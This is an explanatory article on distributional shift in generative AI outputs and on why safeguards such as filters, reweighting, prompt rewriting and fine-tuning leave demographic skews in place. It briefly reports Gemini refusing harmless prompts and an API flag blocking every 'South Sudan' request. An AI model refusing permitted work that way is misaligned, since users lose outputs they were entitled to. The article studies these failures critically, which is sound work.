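# Distributional shift in the outputs of generative AI, and why safeguards do not remove it

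## What distributional shift means for a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound after learning patterns from a very large body of examples. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. If a user asks one to name a country, then asks again in a fresh conversation, the answer may differ. Over a few hundred repetitions, the proportions settle, with one or two countries making up a large share of the answers and most others never appearing.

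Those proportions matter when people take the answers to represent something else. For example, a researcher who has a model invent survey respondents expects them to resemble the public. Distributional shift is the general term for a difference between two distributions that somebody assumed would match. Such differences can persist even when developers add safeguards to prevent unwanted outputs. Explaining why requires some terminology, partly because "distributional shift" covers several kinds of mismatch.

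### One request, many answers

A language model takes a prompt, the text a user submits, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible reply to "Name a country" rather than holding a single answer.

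Many replies amount to the same answer: "Japan", "Japan." and "How about Japan?" all count as Japan. Write x for the prompt, t for a reply and y for a kind of answer. The output distribution q(y|x) is then the total probability of every reply that counts as y:

q(y|x) = Σ P(t|x), summed over all replies t that count as y.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) defines a model's distribution over outcomes in this way, using a small program to extract the answer from each reply. An evaluator usually can't compute the sum exactly, so they estimate it by repeating the request and counting the outcomes. The estimate varies by chance, just as a fair coin tossed 20 times gives exactly ten heads less than one time in five. A difference deserves attention only if it is larger than this kind of noise.

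The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes more probable tokens more likely relative to less probable ones. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have about 79% and 21% at 0.3. Near zero, the software picks the most probable token practically every time.

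The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which developers feed the model massive amounts of diverse data to give it a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the resulting "base model" with further examples and with rewards for desirable outputs.

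Post-training tends to narrow the output distribution. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of models with openly published weights and data, through successive stages of post-training, and compared 13 models on 15 tasks. The same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the training data. The loss came from the weights, the learned numbers inside the model, and not from the step-by-step reasoning format that some of the models use. Weights are harder for a user to change than the format. When one answer is far more likely than any other for a category, that answer is a default, like Japan for "a country".

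### Three mismatches with one name

In most of machine learning, distributional shift means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training or testing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

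Chatbots face a version of this whenever their users change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real English-language prompts from a public collection by date, user group and place. They trained small models on prompts from one setting, tested them on prompts from another, and compared them with models trained on prompts from the test setting. Across 192 such pairings, the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons judged by another model. This figure is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. Prompts differed more by place than by time: on MAUVE, an overlap score where values nearer 0 mean a larger shift, prompts from different regions averaged 0.05 and prompts from different periods averaged 0.54.

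The researcher with the invented survey respondents is concerned with a different mismatch, between the model's outputs and a reference distribution. The evaluator chooses the reference, which may be census shares, equal shares, or the shares in the training data. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls a match between the two "distributional alignment". Jo found that training can produce such a match with human survey answers, and that the match carries over to new questions in the same domain. How well it carried over to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, and the trained models sometimes got worse in unexpected areas, including creative work. A good match on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of a good match on a different set.

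Total variation distance is a convenient measure of the gap. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The same measure can compare a model's outputs under two conditions, such as different wording, surrounding context or model versions, without an outside reference. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests 200 times each at a temperature of 0.3. "Name a country, please." returned Japan 168 times, and "Please name a country." returned Canada 104 times. All the other answers were also Japan or Canada, so the total variation distance between the two sets was 0.36, a large shift for moving one word. Other countries appeared only when they raised the temperature to 1.0. The low temperature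 probably accounts for part of the shift, because it enlarges small differences in probability between answers.

Answers differ even more between model versions. In the same group's tests, GPT-4.1 returned Brazil in 190 of 200 runs, while GPT-5 returned it 4 times and mostly gave Japan. Janowicz and colleagues argue that repeating the most common country in the training data does not by itself readily explain why the default answer shifts so much with a trivial rewording or a change of version.

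A change in the inputs can cause both kinds of change in the outputs. For example, a publisher might use a model to invent doctors for school reading exercises and want half of them to be women. Its testers write long, careful requests, and half the doctors are women. Then teachers start using the tool, and most of them type something like "doctor, 100 words".

| | Share of requests in testing | Share of requests in use | Women among the doctors |
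|---|---|---|---|
| Long requests | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Short requests | 0% | 80% | 20% |

In use, women make up 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20%, or 26%, of the doctors. That is 24 points below both the publisher's reference and women's share in testing. The model is the same one the publisher tested, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of requests. The model already responded differently to long and short requests during testing, but the testers sent only long ones.

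Changes in inputs can also weaken the safeguards on a model's outputs. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) examines systems that steer a model's text with a predictor, a second program that estimates whether the text has some attribute, such as toxicity. The predictor works best on prompts similar to its training samples. Chatbot users ask about a wide range of topics, so many prompts will differ from those samples, and control over the outputs can degrade as a result.

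A model's outputs can shift without any change in its inputs. The swing from Brazil to Japan happened under the same prompt, so an evaluator who watched only the incoming requests would have missed it.

### Shift, bias and error

You can identify an error from a single answer, such as a model giving Paris as the capital of Italy. A shift is harder to catch because every individual answer may be fine. Canada and Japan are both good replies to "Name a country", so one reply can't show whether the model has started giving either of them more often.

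Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to simulate a biased coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A single reply of "Heads" is a legitimate draw from that coin, so the error is visible only across many replies. The same model could correctly state the type and parameters of the distribution for 90% to 100% of the targets in five common families, but its samples were still far from the target distributions. Larger models did no better without special training. Asking a model to describe the right distribution is therefore a poor test of whether its outputs will follow it.

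A shift is a measured difference, and calling it a bias requires a further judgement about what the distribution ought to be. In the publisher example, 26% of the doctors in the outputs were women. If 26% of real doctors in the publisher's country are also women, the same outputs show no shift in that share relative to the country's workforce, but a 24-point shift relative to equal shares. Choosing between these baselines requires a judgement about whether children's exercises should mirror the profession as it is, which cannot be made by calculation alone.

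Some researchers combine shift and bias in one definition. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) treats bias as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution, provided that the reference can represent human expectations, goals or social norms. That definition is workable, but choosing the reference still requires a judgement about what the outputs should look like. Using "shift" for the measured difference and "bias" for the judgement about it lets people agree on the measurement while they disagree about the norm.

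### Safeguards, and the claim that they leave shifts standing

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent unwanted outputs. Five kinds come up again and again:

1. Data filtering removes unwanted material from the training data before the model learns from it.
2. Refusal training, which is part of post-training, teaches the model to decline certain requests.
3. Instructions are standing text that the developer places ahead of the user's prompt, such as a direction to avoid stereotypes.
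4. Prompt rewriting alters the user's request before the model receives it, for instance by adding varied ethnicities to a request for a picture of a crowd.
5. Output filters inspect a finished text or image and block it if it breaks the rules.

Products usually combine several safeguards. ChatGPT Images 2.5 refuses some requests at the outset, then uses a separate monitoring model to check the inputs and then the finished picture, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2026).

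Refusals and output filters are per-output checks, which judge one request or output at a time. Prompt rewriting for diversity is a distribution-level safeguard, because it is meant to change how often each kind of output occurs.

Janowicz and colleagues argued in March 2026 that distributional shifts in generative systems are difficult to evaluate or control "even when explicit safeguards are already in place". Their own evidence is too slight to establish a general difficulty. It comes from one exercise with one model, and they present it as an exploratory probe. GPT-4o invented residents of Los Angeles, and fresh sessions of the model then picked out characters with criminal records for a crime story. The researchers decline to call the resulting shift racial bias.

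There is reason to expect a shift, though, because standard post-training rewards score each response individually, and a distribution, as Arabi and colleagues point out, is a property of many draws. A per-output check has the same limitation. It could correctly pass every one of the publisher's doctors while the share of women fell from 50% to 26%.

An evaluator first has to choose a reference, because a shift can only be measured against one, and then count the places and people that appear in the model's outputs. With those counts as a baseline, the evaluator can change the wording and context of requests to see whether a safeguard still holds, and then test task chains, in which the output of one request becomes the input of the next. The evaluator has to count again after release, because the users and the model versions change.

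## What each safeguard checks, and what it misses

Suppose the publisher that wanted invented doctors for its reading exercises now wants pictures of them. A designer types "a doctor in a hospital corridor" into ChatGPT, and the request goes through several safeguards before a picture appears. Refusals, prompt filters and output filters are per-output checks. Data filtering, prompt rewriting and fine-tuning towards chosen shares affect the whole output distribution and fail in different ways.

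### One request through the filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives the order in which the per-output checks run:

1. Upstream refusal: classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, compare the written request with OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks one, the system refuses it before the image model starts work.
2. Input blocking: a separate "safety reasoning model" checks all the text and pictures going into the image generator, including any photograph the designer has uploaded.
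3. Output blocking: the same safety model checks the finished picture before the designer sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one more check, which looks at uploaded pictures and prompts together to find malicious edits.

Each safeguard checks whether a single request or picture breaks a rule about something like violence or sexual content. A picture of a male doctor in a corridor breaks none of these rules. Suppose the publisher makes the request 1,000 times and 950 of the pictures show men. All 1,000 pictures pass every check, and the log shows zero violations.

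Making the filter stricter wouldn't help, because none of the 950 pictures should be blocked individually. The filter would need a running count of past pictures and a limit on how many can show men, and OpenAI describes neither.

A little algebra shows when a filter changes the shares. Let q(y|x) be the share of pictures of kind y that the model generates for prompt x, and let a(y) be the fraction of those pictures that the filter lets through. The shares that users see are then

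q′(y|x) = q(y|x) · a(y) / Σ q(z|x) · a(z), summed over all kinds z.

If the filter passes pictures of men and women at the same rate, a cancels out and q′ equals q, so any skew in the model's output remains. Unequal pass rates add a skew from the filter itself. For example, if a model generates 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of the pictures of men and 10% of those of women, users see 490 pictures of men and 450 of women.

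Filters may remove pictures of some groups more often than others. While testing an early version of its DALL·E 3 image generator, OpenAI found that harmless prompts sometimes produced suggestive pictures, and that the problem was most noticeable in pictures of women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the system responds to such a picture by running the prompt again while steering away from suggestive content. This distorts the proportion of women in the output less than discarding the picture would, because each discarded picture of a woman reduces the number of women shown.

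Refusals can remove an answer altogether. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, set out to generate pictures of people from 209 countries with DALL·E 3. OpenAI's API raised a safety flag whenever a prompt included "South Sudan", so the study covers only 208. Each refusal may have looked like reasonable caution, but together they left the study with no pictures for South Sudan.

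### What the 2026 system cards measure

OpenAI tests its filters with adversarial prompts it writes to provoke pictures that break its rules. For Images 2.5, it reported three outcomes: the model made a safe picture, it made an unsafe picture that the filters blocked, or it made an unsafe picture that the filters missed.

| | Safe picture | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst model | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
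| Images 2.5, Flare model | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 (baseline) | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

These are good results for prompts meant to defeat the system, and ordinary users would presumably see far fewer unsafe pictures. The improvement over Images 2.0 is less certain, because OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant and that the findings apply to a fixed set of test prompts. The choice of test matters, since the earlier card reported that Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for only about 0.9% of the adversarial attempts in its test.

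OpenAI breaks the 2.5 results down by policy area, including sexual content, hate, gore, political content and wrongdoing. It reports no measure of demographic representation in either card, although it published representation figures for an image model in 2025. A model could score perfectly in the hate category and still draw 95% of doctors as men, because none of the pictures would be hateful.

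The 2.0 card also shows how a filter performs when the mix of outputs changes. OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts in "instant" mode and in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few violations the first time that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. An automated grader decided which pictures broke a rule, by consensus over ten judgements. Recall is the share of rule-breaking pictures that a check detects.

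| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Rule-breaking pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe output | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The filters missed one violation in eight in thinking mode, against one in 26 in instant mode, and yet the share of safe output was practically the same. Both results follow from one formula. If v is the share of generated pictures that break a rule and r is the combined recall, then

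safe output = 1 − v(1 − r).

This gives 1 − 0.220 × 0.039, or 99.1%, for instant mode and 1 − 0.067 × 0.125, or 99.2%, for thinking mode. In thinking mode, the filters let through a larger fraction of the bad pictures, but the model produces far fewer of them. OpenAI attributes this drop to the thinking model's training, which teaches it to turn an adversarial request into a safe one.

That explains v but not the drop in recall. The most likely reason for the drop is that the thinking model handled the blatant cases itself, leaving mostly subtle ones for the filters. As an invented example, suppose a model makes 80 blatant violations and 20 subtle ones, and the filters catch all of the blatant ones and 16 of the subtle ones. Recall is 96%. If the next model makes only 10 blatant violations and the same 20 subtle ones, the filters catch 26 out of 30, and recall falls to 87%, even though they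 catch the same share of each type as before and still miss four pictures.

OpenAI can fairly claim that the system as a whole was equally safe in both modes, but a filter's recall depends on the model whose outputs it checks. The 96.1% recall measured in instant mode did not hold in thinking mode, even though the users' prompts hadn't changed.

### Safer pictures, fewer women pilots

A system can score as safer on a filter while its portrayal of people becomes more lopsided. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found this in three successive versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly available weights: versions 1.5 and 2.1 from late 2022, and XL from July 2023. These models are old, but few studies have measured both safety and lopsidedness in the same systems.

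To test safety, the researchers collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures and generated ten pictures per prompt with each version. An automatic checker flagged 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. At least part of the improvement probably came from data filtering, since the developers of version 2.1 removed adult content from its training data. XL's developers didn't disclose their filtering.

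To measure bias, the researchers asked each version for 50 pictures of people in each of ten occupations. Attribute classifiers labeled each picture for attributes such as perceived gender, and human annotators settled disagreements. The researchers measured the distance between the gender shares and an even split. With two categories, their measure equals total variation distance, so 0 means half men and half women and 0.5 means one gender only. The average distance rose from 0.417 to 0.456 to 0.490 across the three versions. In XL, the more common gender made up 99% of the pictures for an average occupation.

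Version 1.5 generated images of only one gender for two of the ten occupations, and XL did so for eight. The share of men rose from 55% to 100% among cooks and from 84% to 100% among pilots. A safety checker would not flag any of these images of cooks or pilots.

The trend doesn't hold for every measure. When the prompts described traits instead of occupations ("attractive person", "poor person"), the gender distance fell from 0.391 to 0.357 before rising to 0.411. Race in the occupation pictures showed no steady trend, and the race labels are less reliable, because the two race classifiers agreed on only 56% of pictures, compared with 92% for gender. The developers also changed the training data, the text-reading component and the model size between versions, so the study can't establish that making the model safer made it more biased. The results do show that a falling rate of unsafe pictures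 can't be used to infer who appears in the safe ones.

### Filtering the training data, then correcting for the filter

OpenAI traced one demographic shift to its own safety filter. Before training DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the data. To see what the filter did, it trained two copies of a smaller model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more images of men than women, and the filtered model generated almost exclusively men.

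OpenAI hypothesized that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers that did the filtering may themselves have been biased. Either would make the filter delete more pictures of women. Consistent with this, filtering cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

Those percentages alone look too small to explain the results for chief executives. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined total to about 48%. The filter may have removed some kinds of picture at a much higher rate than average, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. Either way, an evaluator who had seen only the caption counts would have expected a mild change in the outputs.

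The correction, called reweighting, makes the surviving pictures count for more in training where the filter removed many others like them. OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered data, and set the weight of each picture to

weight = P(full | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture came from the full data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, so the picture counts four times. OpenAI kept the classifier crude so that it would pick up broad categories rather than relearn the filter's exact rule. After reweighting, the changes in "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, and a model trained with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

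OpenAI applied this correction to the pictures rather than tuning it on a set of prompts. It then checked the result on hand-picked words and known bad examples, and found that most of the words improved. The reference distribution was the unfiltered data, in which chief executives were already mostly men. OpenAI acknowledged this, and described bias in the original data as a separate and difficult problem. Even if the correction had worked completely, the prompt "a ceo" would still have produced mostly men. Reweighting also can't bring back the pictures the filter deleted. Counting one picture four times restores the share of its kind but adds no variety.

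For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images less aggressive and added narrower filters for the worst material. OpenAI says this change enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting happens at every request, unlike filtering, which happens once, before training. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture from DALL·E 3, a language model first expands the request into a longer description, and the image model receives only the expanded version. The practice is older than DALL·E 3. *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites evidence found by Thao Phan and Fabian Offert in 2022 that DALL·E 2 inserted diversifying words into users' requests.

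In OpenAI's trial of an early DALL·E 3, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned the prompt-rewriting step to describe a more diverse range of people whenever a prompt left their characteristics open. According to The Decoder, which extracted them from the system, the standing instructions were to specify gender and race without bias, especially for subjects such as professions with a history of bias.

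The rewriter has to name these characteristics explicitly, because adding scenery rarely changes who is in the picture. *ContextBias* (2026) tested four image models on 92 roles and 1,656 prompts with controlled changes of context. These changes altered the setting and camera framing, but many of the demographic features that the models associated with a role stayed the same. Adding a hospital corridor to the publisher's prompt may well change the background without changing the doctor's demographic features.

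OpenAI scored several setups by how closely the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instructions alone raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second round of rewriting by a specially trained model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because the second round made the system slower and more complex.

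Problems arose with prompts other than vague requests for a person. Early versions of the rewriter added people to scenes that had none and gave human characteristics to non-human subjects. A description of one person could also affect how another looked. When a prompt asked for a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man with a guitar, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although nothing in the prompt called for it. Replacing "Asian" with "African" had no such effect. OpenAI also acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match the population of any real culture or region.

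Prompt rewriting was also not originally aimed at prompts that specify a nationality, and it can make the people in those pictures more alike. Alsudais asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of a couple from each of 208 countries cooking at home, and of a group from each country playing soccer in a public park. OpenAI's interface returned the rewritten prompts with the pictures.

| | Cooking | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
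| Rewritten prompts containing "traditional" | 88.46% | 4.33% |
| Pictures with someone in traditional clothing | 52.88% | 27.4% |

Neither original request contained the word "traditional". For Saudi Arabia, the rewritten request described the couple wearing traditional Saudi attire and preparing a traditional Saudi dish. For the cooking request, the rewriting is probably partly responsible for the clothes, though "traditional" often described the food.

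Only nine of the 208 rewritten soccer prompts contained the word, but 57 soccer pictures showed traditional clothing, so at least 48 of those came about without it. Alsudais concludes that rewriting can't be the only cause and suggests that the training data may matter more. Somebody was playing in clothes unsuited to the game in 17% of the soccer pictures, and in 52% of those for countries in the Middle East and North Africa. One picture per country in each scenario is little evidence about any single country, but the regional pattern was similar in a smaller set of pictures from 2024.

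### Training the model towards target shares

Unlike rewriting, fine-tuning changes the image model itself, by training the finished model further. Standard post-training scores one output at a time, but Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) scored a whole batch of pictures against a target in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*.

At each training step, their method generates a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each picture shows, for example, a man or a woman. The method then finds the smallest set of label changes that would bring the batch to the target shares. If nine of ten pictures of a doctor show men and the target is one half, then, roughly speaking, four of the men are relabelled "woman", starting with those the classifier was least sure were men. The other six pictures keep their labels. Training pushes the model towards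 the new labels, while a second penalty discourages it from changing the rest of the picture.

The user chooses the target, which need not be an even split. Shen and colleagues steered ages to 75% young and 25% old while also reducing gender and racial bias. They trained on prompts about occupations and reported marked reductions in bias on such prompts. They also showed examples of the effect carrying over to styles and settings outside the training set, such as an oil painting of a philosopher reading.

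In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) later ran a harder test on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned by this method. They compared it with the original model on prompts written by people, neutral prompts written by a language model, and prompts found by an automated search. In the search, a language model was told to write natural-sounding prompts without mentioning gender, while classifiers attached to the image model steered the language model towards wording that produced more images of men. The researchers discarded any prompts that still revealed gender.

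| Share of men in the pictures | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 53% | 49% |
| Neutral prompts from a language model | 69% | 59% |
| Prompts from the search for men | 91% | 76% |

The fine-tuned model drew fewer men on all three sets, so the training carried over to new prompts, but only partly. The training removed about half of the excess of men on the neutral prompts and somewhat less than half on the searched prompts.

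The 76% comes from wording chosen to produce men, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user would get. The 59% is closer to that, although it still depends on one language model's estimate of which prompts are plausible. The near-perfect 49% may also mislead because it is an average over many prompts, and a model that drew only male engineers and only female nurses could score 50%. The original model's 53% looks balanced too, but the same researchers found prompts about a single occupation for which it drew men every time.

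Plitsis and colleagues report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. This result and the stability that *ContextBias* found can both be true, because most changes of context may have little effect on the person shown while a few phrases, which a search can find, have large effects. *How Bias Binds* (2025) attributes the gap to studies concentrating on prompts with a single object, and reports that current debiasing methods fail significantly when a prompt combines objects with attributes.

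*LightFair* (2025) tests its method for debiasing occupations on 16 general prompts from real users, and presents it as a success that the pictures were almost identical to the original model's. Users would want that for a picture of a tiger or a sunflower. It would be a problem for prompts about people with no stated occupation, since the old defaults would presumably remain. The test hardly addresses that case, because many of the examples are animals, plants, landscapes and named celebrities.

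The developers have a reasonable case for all these measures. Reweighting largely undid the effect of the filter, the tuned instructions produced more varied prompts from vague requests, and fine-tuning moved the shares in the intended direction even on prompts chosen to defeat it. The developers also had good reason to act, because a model left alone is not neutral. The early DALL·E 3 tended to show young white women, and a request for chief executives can return a page of men. But the evidence of success comes mostly from the kinds of prompt the developers had in mind. On other prompts the effect may be weaker, and sometimes it is too strong.

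### When the added diversity is wrong

In February 2024 Google's Gemini app began producing pictures of historical figures with obviously wrong ethnicities. Janowicz and colleagues cite its pictures of Black, Asian and female German soldiers of the Nazi era as a likely overcorrection. The pictures spread widely online, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people the day before it published an explanation, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

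Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had launched the feature three weeks earlier and had tuned it to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Raghavan gave football players and someone walking a dog as examples of requests that suited this tuning, but conceded that it "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Those cases included particular historical settings and requests that named a type of person, such as a white veterinarian with a dog.

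Raghavan also said that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. So two safeguards failed in the same product at the same time. The distribution-level safeguard changed who appeared in the pictures, and the per-output check withheld pictures that users should have had.

Raghavan gave no figures. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the same kind of error in DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They collected 756 groups of participants in real historical events and used Wikipedia and a language model to label which races or genders took part. Two human annotators checked a sample of 130 and judged about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then asked the models for pictures of each group with and without an added instruction, such as one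 asking for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and used a classifier to label the faces.

One measure of excess diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number that took part in the event, divided by the number of possible groups. With seven racial categories, a picture showing three races at an event that involved one scores 2/7, or 29%. DALL·E 3's average score for race was 19% without a diversity instruction and 28% or 31% with one, depending on the wording. With an instruction, the accuracy of the racial groups it showed fell from 65% to about 56%. Stable Diffusion's accuracy also fell by three to five points.

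Wan and colleagues report a 182% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, which overstates the damage. That figure matches the average of four relative changes for DALL·E 3. The two for gender are each above 300%, largely because the starting score for gender was only 5%. One set of gender scores for DALL·E 3 is also identical to a set for Stable Diffusion on all four measures, to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error. The results for race are safer to rely on, and they still show a substantial loss of accuracy.

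DALL·E 3's starting score of 19% means its images showed about 1.3 racial groups too many before the researchers asked for diversity. They used the model through OpenAI's interface, which automatically rewrites prompts, so their baseline may already have included OpenAI's own diversity measure. Classifier mistakes could also have added groups that weren't in the images.

The same experiment tested a remedy in which a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added those facts to the prompt before DALL·E 3 drew the picture. With the diversity instruction still in place, accuracy for racial groups rose to about 69%, compared with 65% for pictures made without a diversity instruction, and the excess of groups fell to between 14% and 15%. A diversity instruction therefore need not reduce accuracy if the system first finds out who belongs in the picture. The system can look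 this up for the signing of a treaty, but "a doctor in a hospital corridor" has no list of participants, so somebody has to decide what share of the pictures each group should have.

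## Choosing what to compare the outputs with

Deciding what share of the pictures each group should have means choosing a reference distribution. Much depends on that choice, as a test of GPT-4o by Janowicz and colleagues shows. They asked the model eight times for 50 realistic personas representative of the "greater Los Angeles area". This produced 381 usable personas: 135 Hispanic or Latino, 102 White, 75 Black, 67 Asian and 2 of any other race.

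Black people make up 19.7% of these personas, about two and a half times their share of Los Angeles County's population. This is almost exactly the 20% they would have in an equal split among five groups, but well below the 25% they would have if the evaluator dropped "other" and counted four.

### The candidates

Population shares are the natural reference when the outputs stand in for real people. A researcher who interviews invented residents to predict how real ones would answer needs the right mix of people, as a pollster does. Janowicz and colleagues compare their personas with demographic statistics, and note that people already use such personas to represent parts of the real population. One drawback is that small groups rarely appear. Non-Hispanic American Indians make up about 0.2% of Los Angeles County, so a perfectly representative list of 50 would include one about one time in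 eleven.

Comparing outputs with an equal split between groups requires no outside data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) defines bias as a deviation from an even split between men and women, and Wu and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion against the same split. The argument for this standard is that a request for "a doctor" gives no reason to prefer either gender. It works less well for ethnicity, because each group's equal share depends on how many groups the evaluator chooses to count.

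Shares within an occupation are a narrower kind of population share. If someone asks for a picture of a nurse, the share of women among nurses, rather than among all residents, shows whether the model exaggerates a real imbalance. However, a workforce is partly a product of past exclusion, which a publisher of children's exercises may not want to reproduce. Small samples are also a problem. The Los Angeles personas have occupations, but the 381 people are spread over so many jobs that there are too few in each to compare.

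The training data is the right reference for a developer who wants to know whether the model adds its own skew. OpenAI in effect used this reference when it reweighted DALL·E 2 to try to restore the balance of the unfiltered pictures. Outsiders can't use it for GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't published that model's training data. A comparison with the training data also doesn't show whether the outputs resemble the real world. Seshadri and colleagues note that comparisons with training data and with real-world statistics "answer fundamentally different questions".

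Outputs can also be compared with what the user asked for, and the case for doing so is strong when the request is explicit. Google conceded that Gemini should have followed a request for a white veterinarian, and Shen and colleagues let the user set the target shares for their fine-tuning method. In the Los Angeles case, the user asked for "representative" personas, so the right reference is population shares rather than equal shares. But the evaluator still has to decide where greater Los Angeles ends and whether to count children, because the request specified neither.

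### Lining up the categories

The U.S. census asks about race and Hispanic origin separately, so a Hispanic resident can also be White, Black or Asian. Official tables differ in whether they also count Hispanic residents by race. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Los Angeles County, California*, a page of recent estimates, puts the county's "White alone" share at 62.9%. The California Department of Finance's *2020 Census Redistricting Data Profile*, which counts Hispanic residents only as Hispanic, puts it at 25.6%. Most of the difference comes from Hispanic residents whom the Bureau's estimates count as White.

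White people make up 26.8% of the personas. An evaluator who picked the wrong table would conclude that GPT-4o had left out more than half of the county's White residents, when it had slightly overrepresented them.

Janowicz and colleagues count Hispanic people as a separate group, so only the state's table matches their categories. Its smaller categories (American Indian, Pacific Islander, some other race, and two or more races) go into "other". The five-county row below adds Orange, Riverside, San Bernardino and Ventura counties to Los Angeles County. Together, the five are a common definition of "greater Los Angeles".

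| | Hispanic | White | Black | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's personas | 35.4% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 17.6% | 0.5% |
| City of Los Angeles, 2020 | 46.9% | 28.9% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Los Angeles County, 2020 | 48.0% | 25.6% | 7.6% | 14.7% | 4.1% |
| Los Angeles County, adults only | 44.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Five counties, 2020 | 46.3% | 29.4% | 6.1% | 13.8% | 4.4% |

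The adults-only row matters because most of the personas are aged 25 to 54, and Hispanic people make up a smaller share of the county's adults than of its children. Part of the apparent shortage of Hispanic personas is therefore a shortage of children. An evaluator could reasonably treat that as a separate fault, or as no fault if the personas are meant to answer a survey for adults.

The eight requests asked for 400 personas in total, so 19 are missing from the count. They can't explain the shortage, because even if all 19 had been Hispanic, the Hispanic share would have been 38.5%, still below every Hispanic share in the table.

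### Three measures of the gap

Total variation distance takes the least arithmetic. The list's shares differ from the county's by 12.5 percentage points for Hispanic people, 1.2 for White, 12.1 for Black, 2.9 for Asian and 3.6 for other. Half the sum of these differences is 16.1 points, so the distance is 0.161. This is the fraction of personas that would need a different label for the list to match the county, or about 61 of the 381.

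Total variation distance treats a five-point gap the same way whether the group is large or small. The chi-square statistic doesn't. It compares the observed count O in each group with the count E that the reference predicts:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

| Against Los Angeles County | Observed | Expected | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 135 | 182.8 | 12.5 |
| White | 102 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
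| Black | 75 | 28.9 | 73.3 |
| Asian | 67 | 56.1 | 2.1 |
| Other | 2 | 15.6 | 11.9 |
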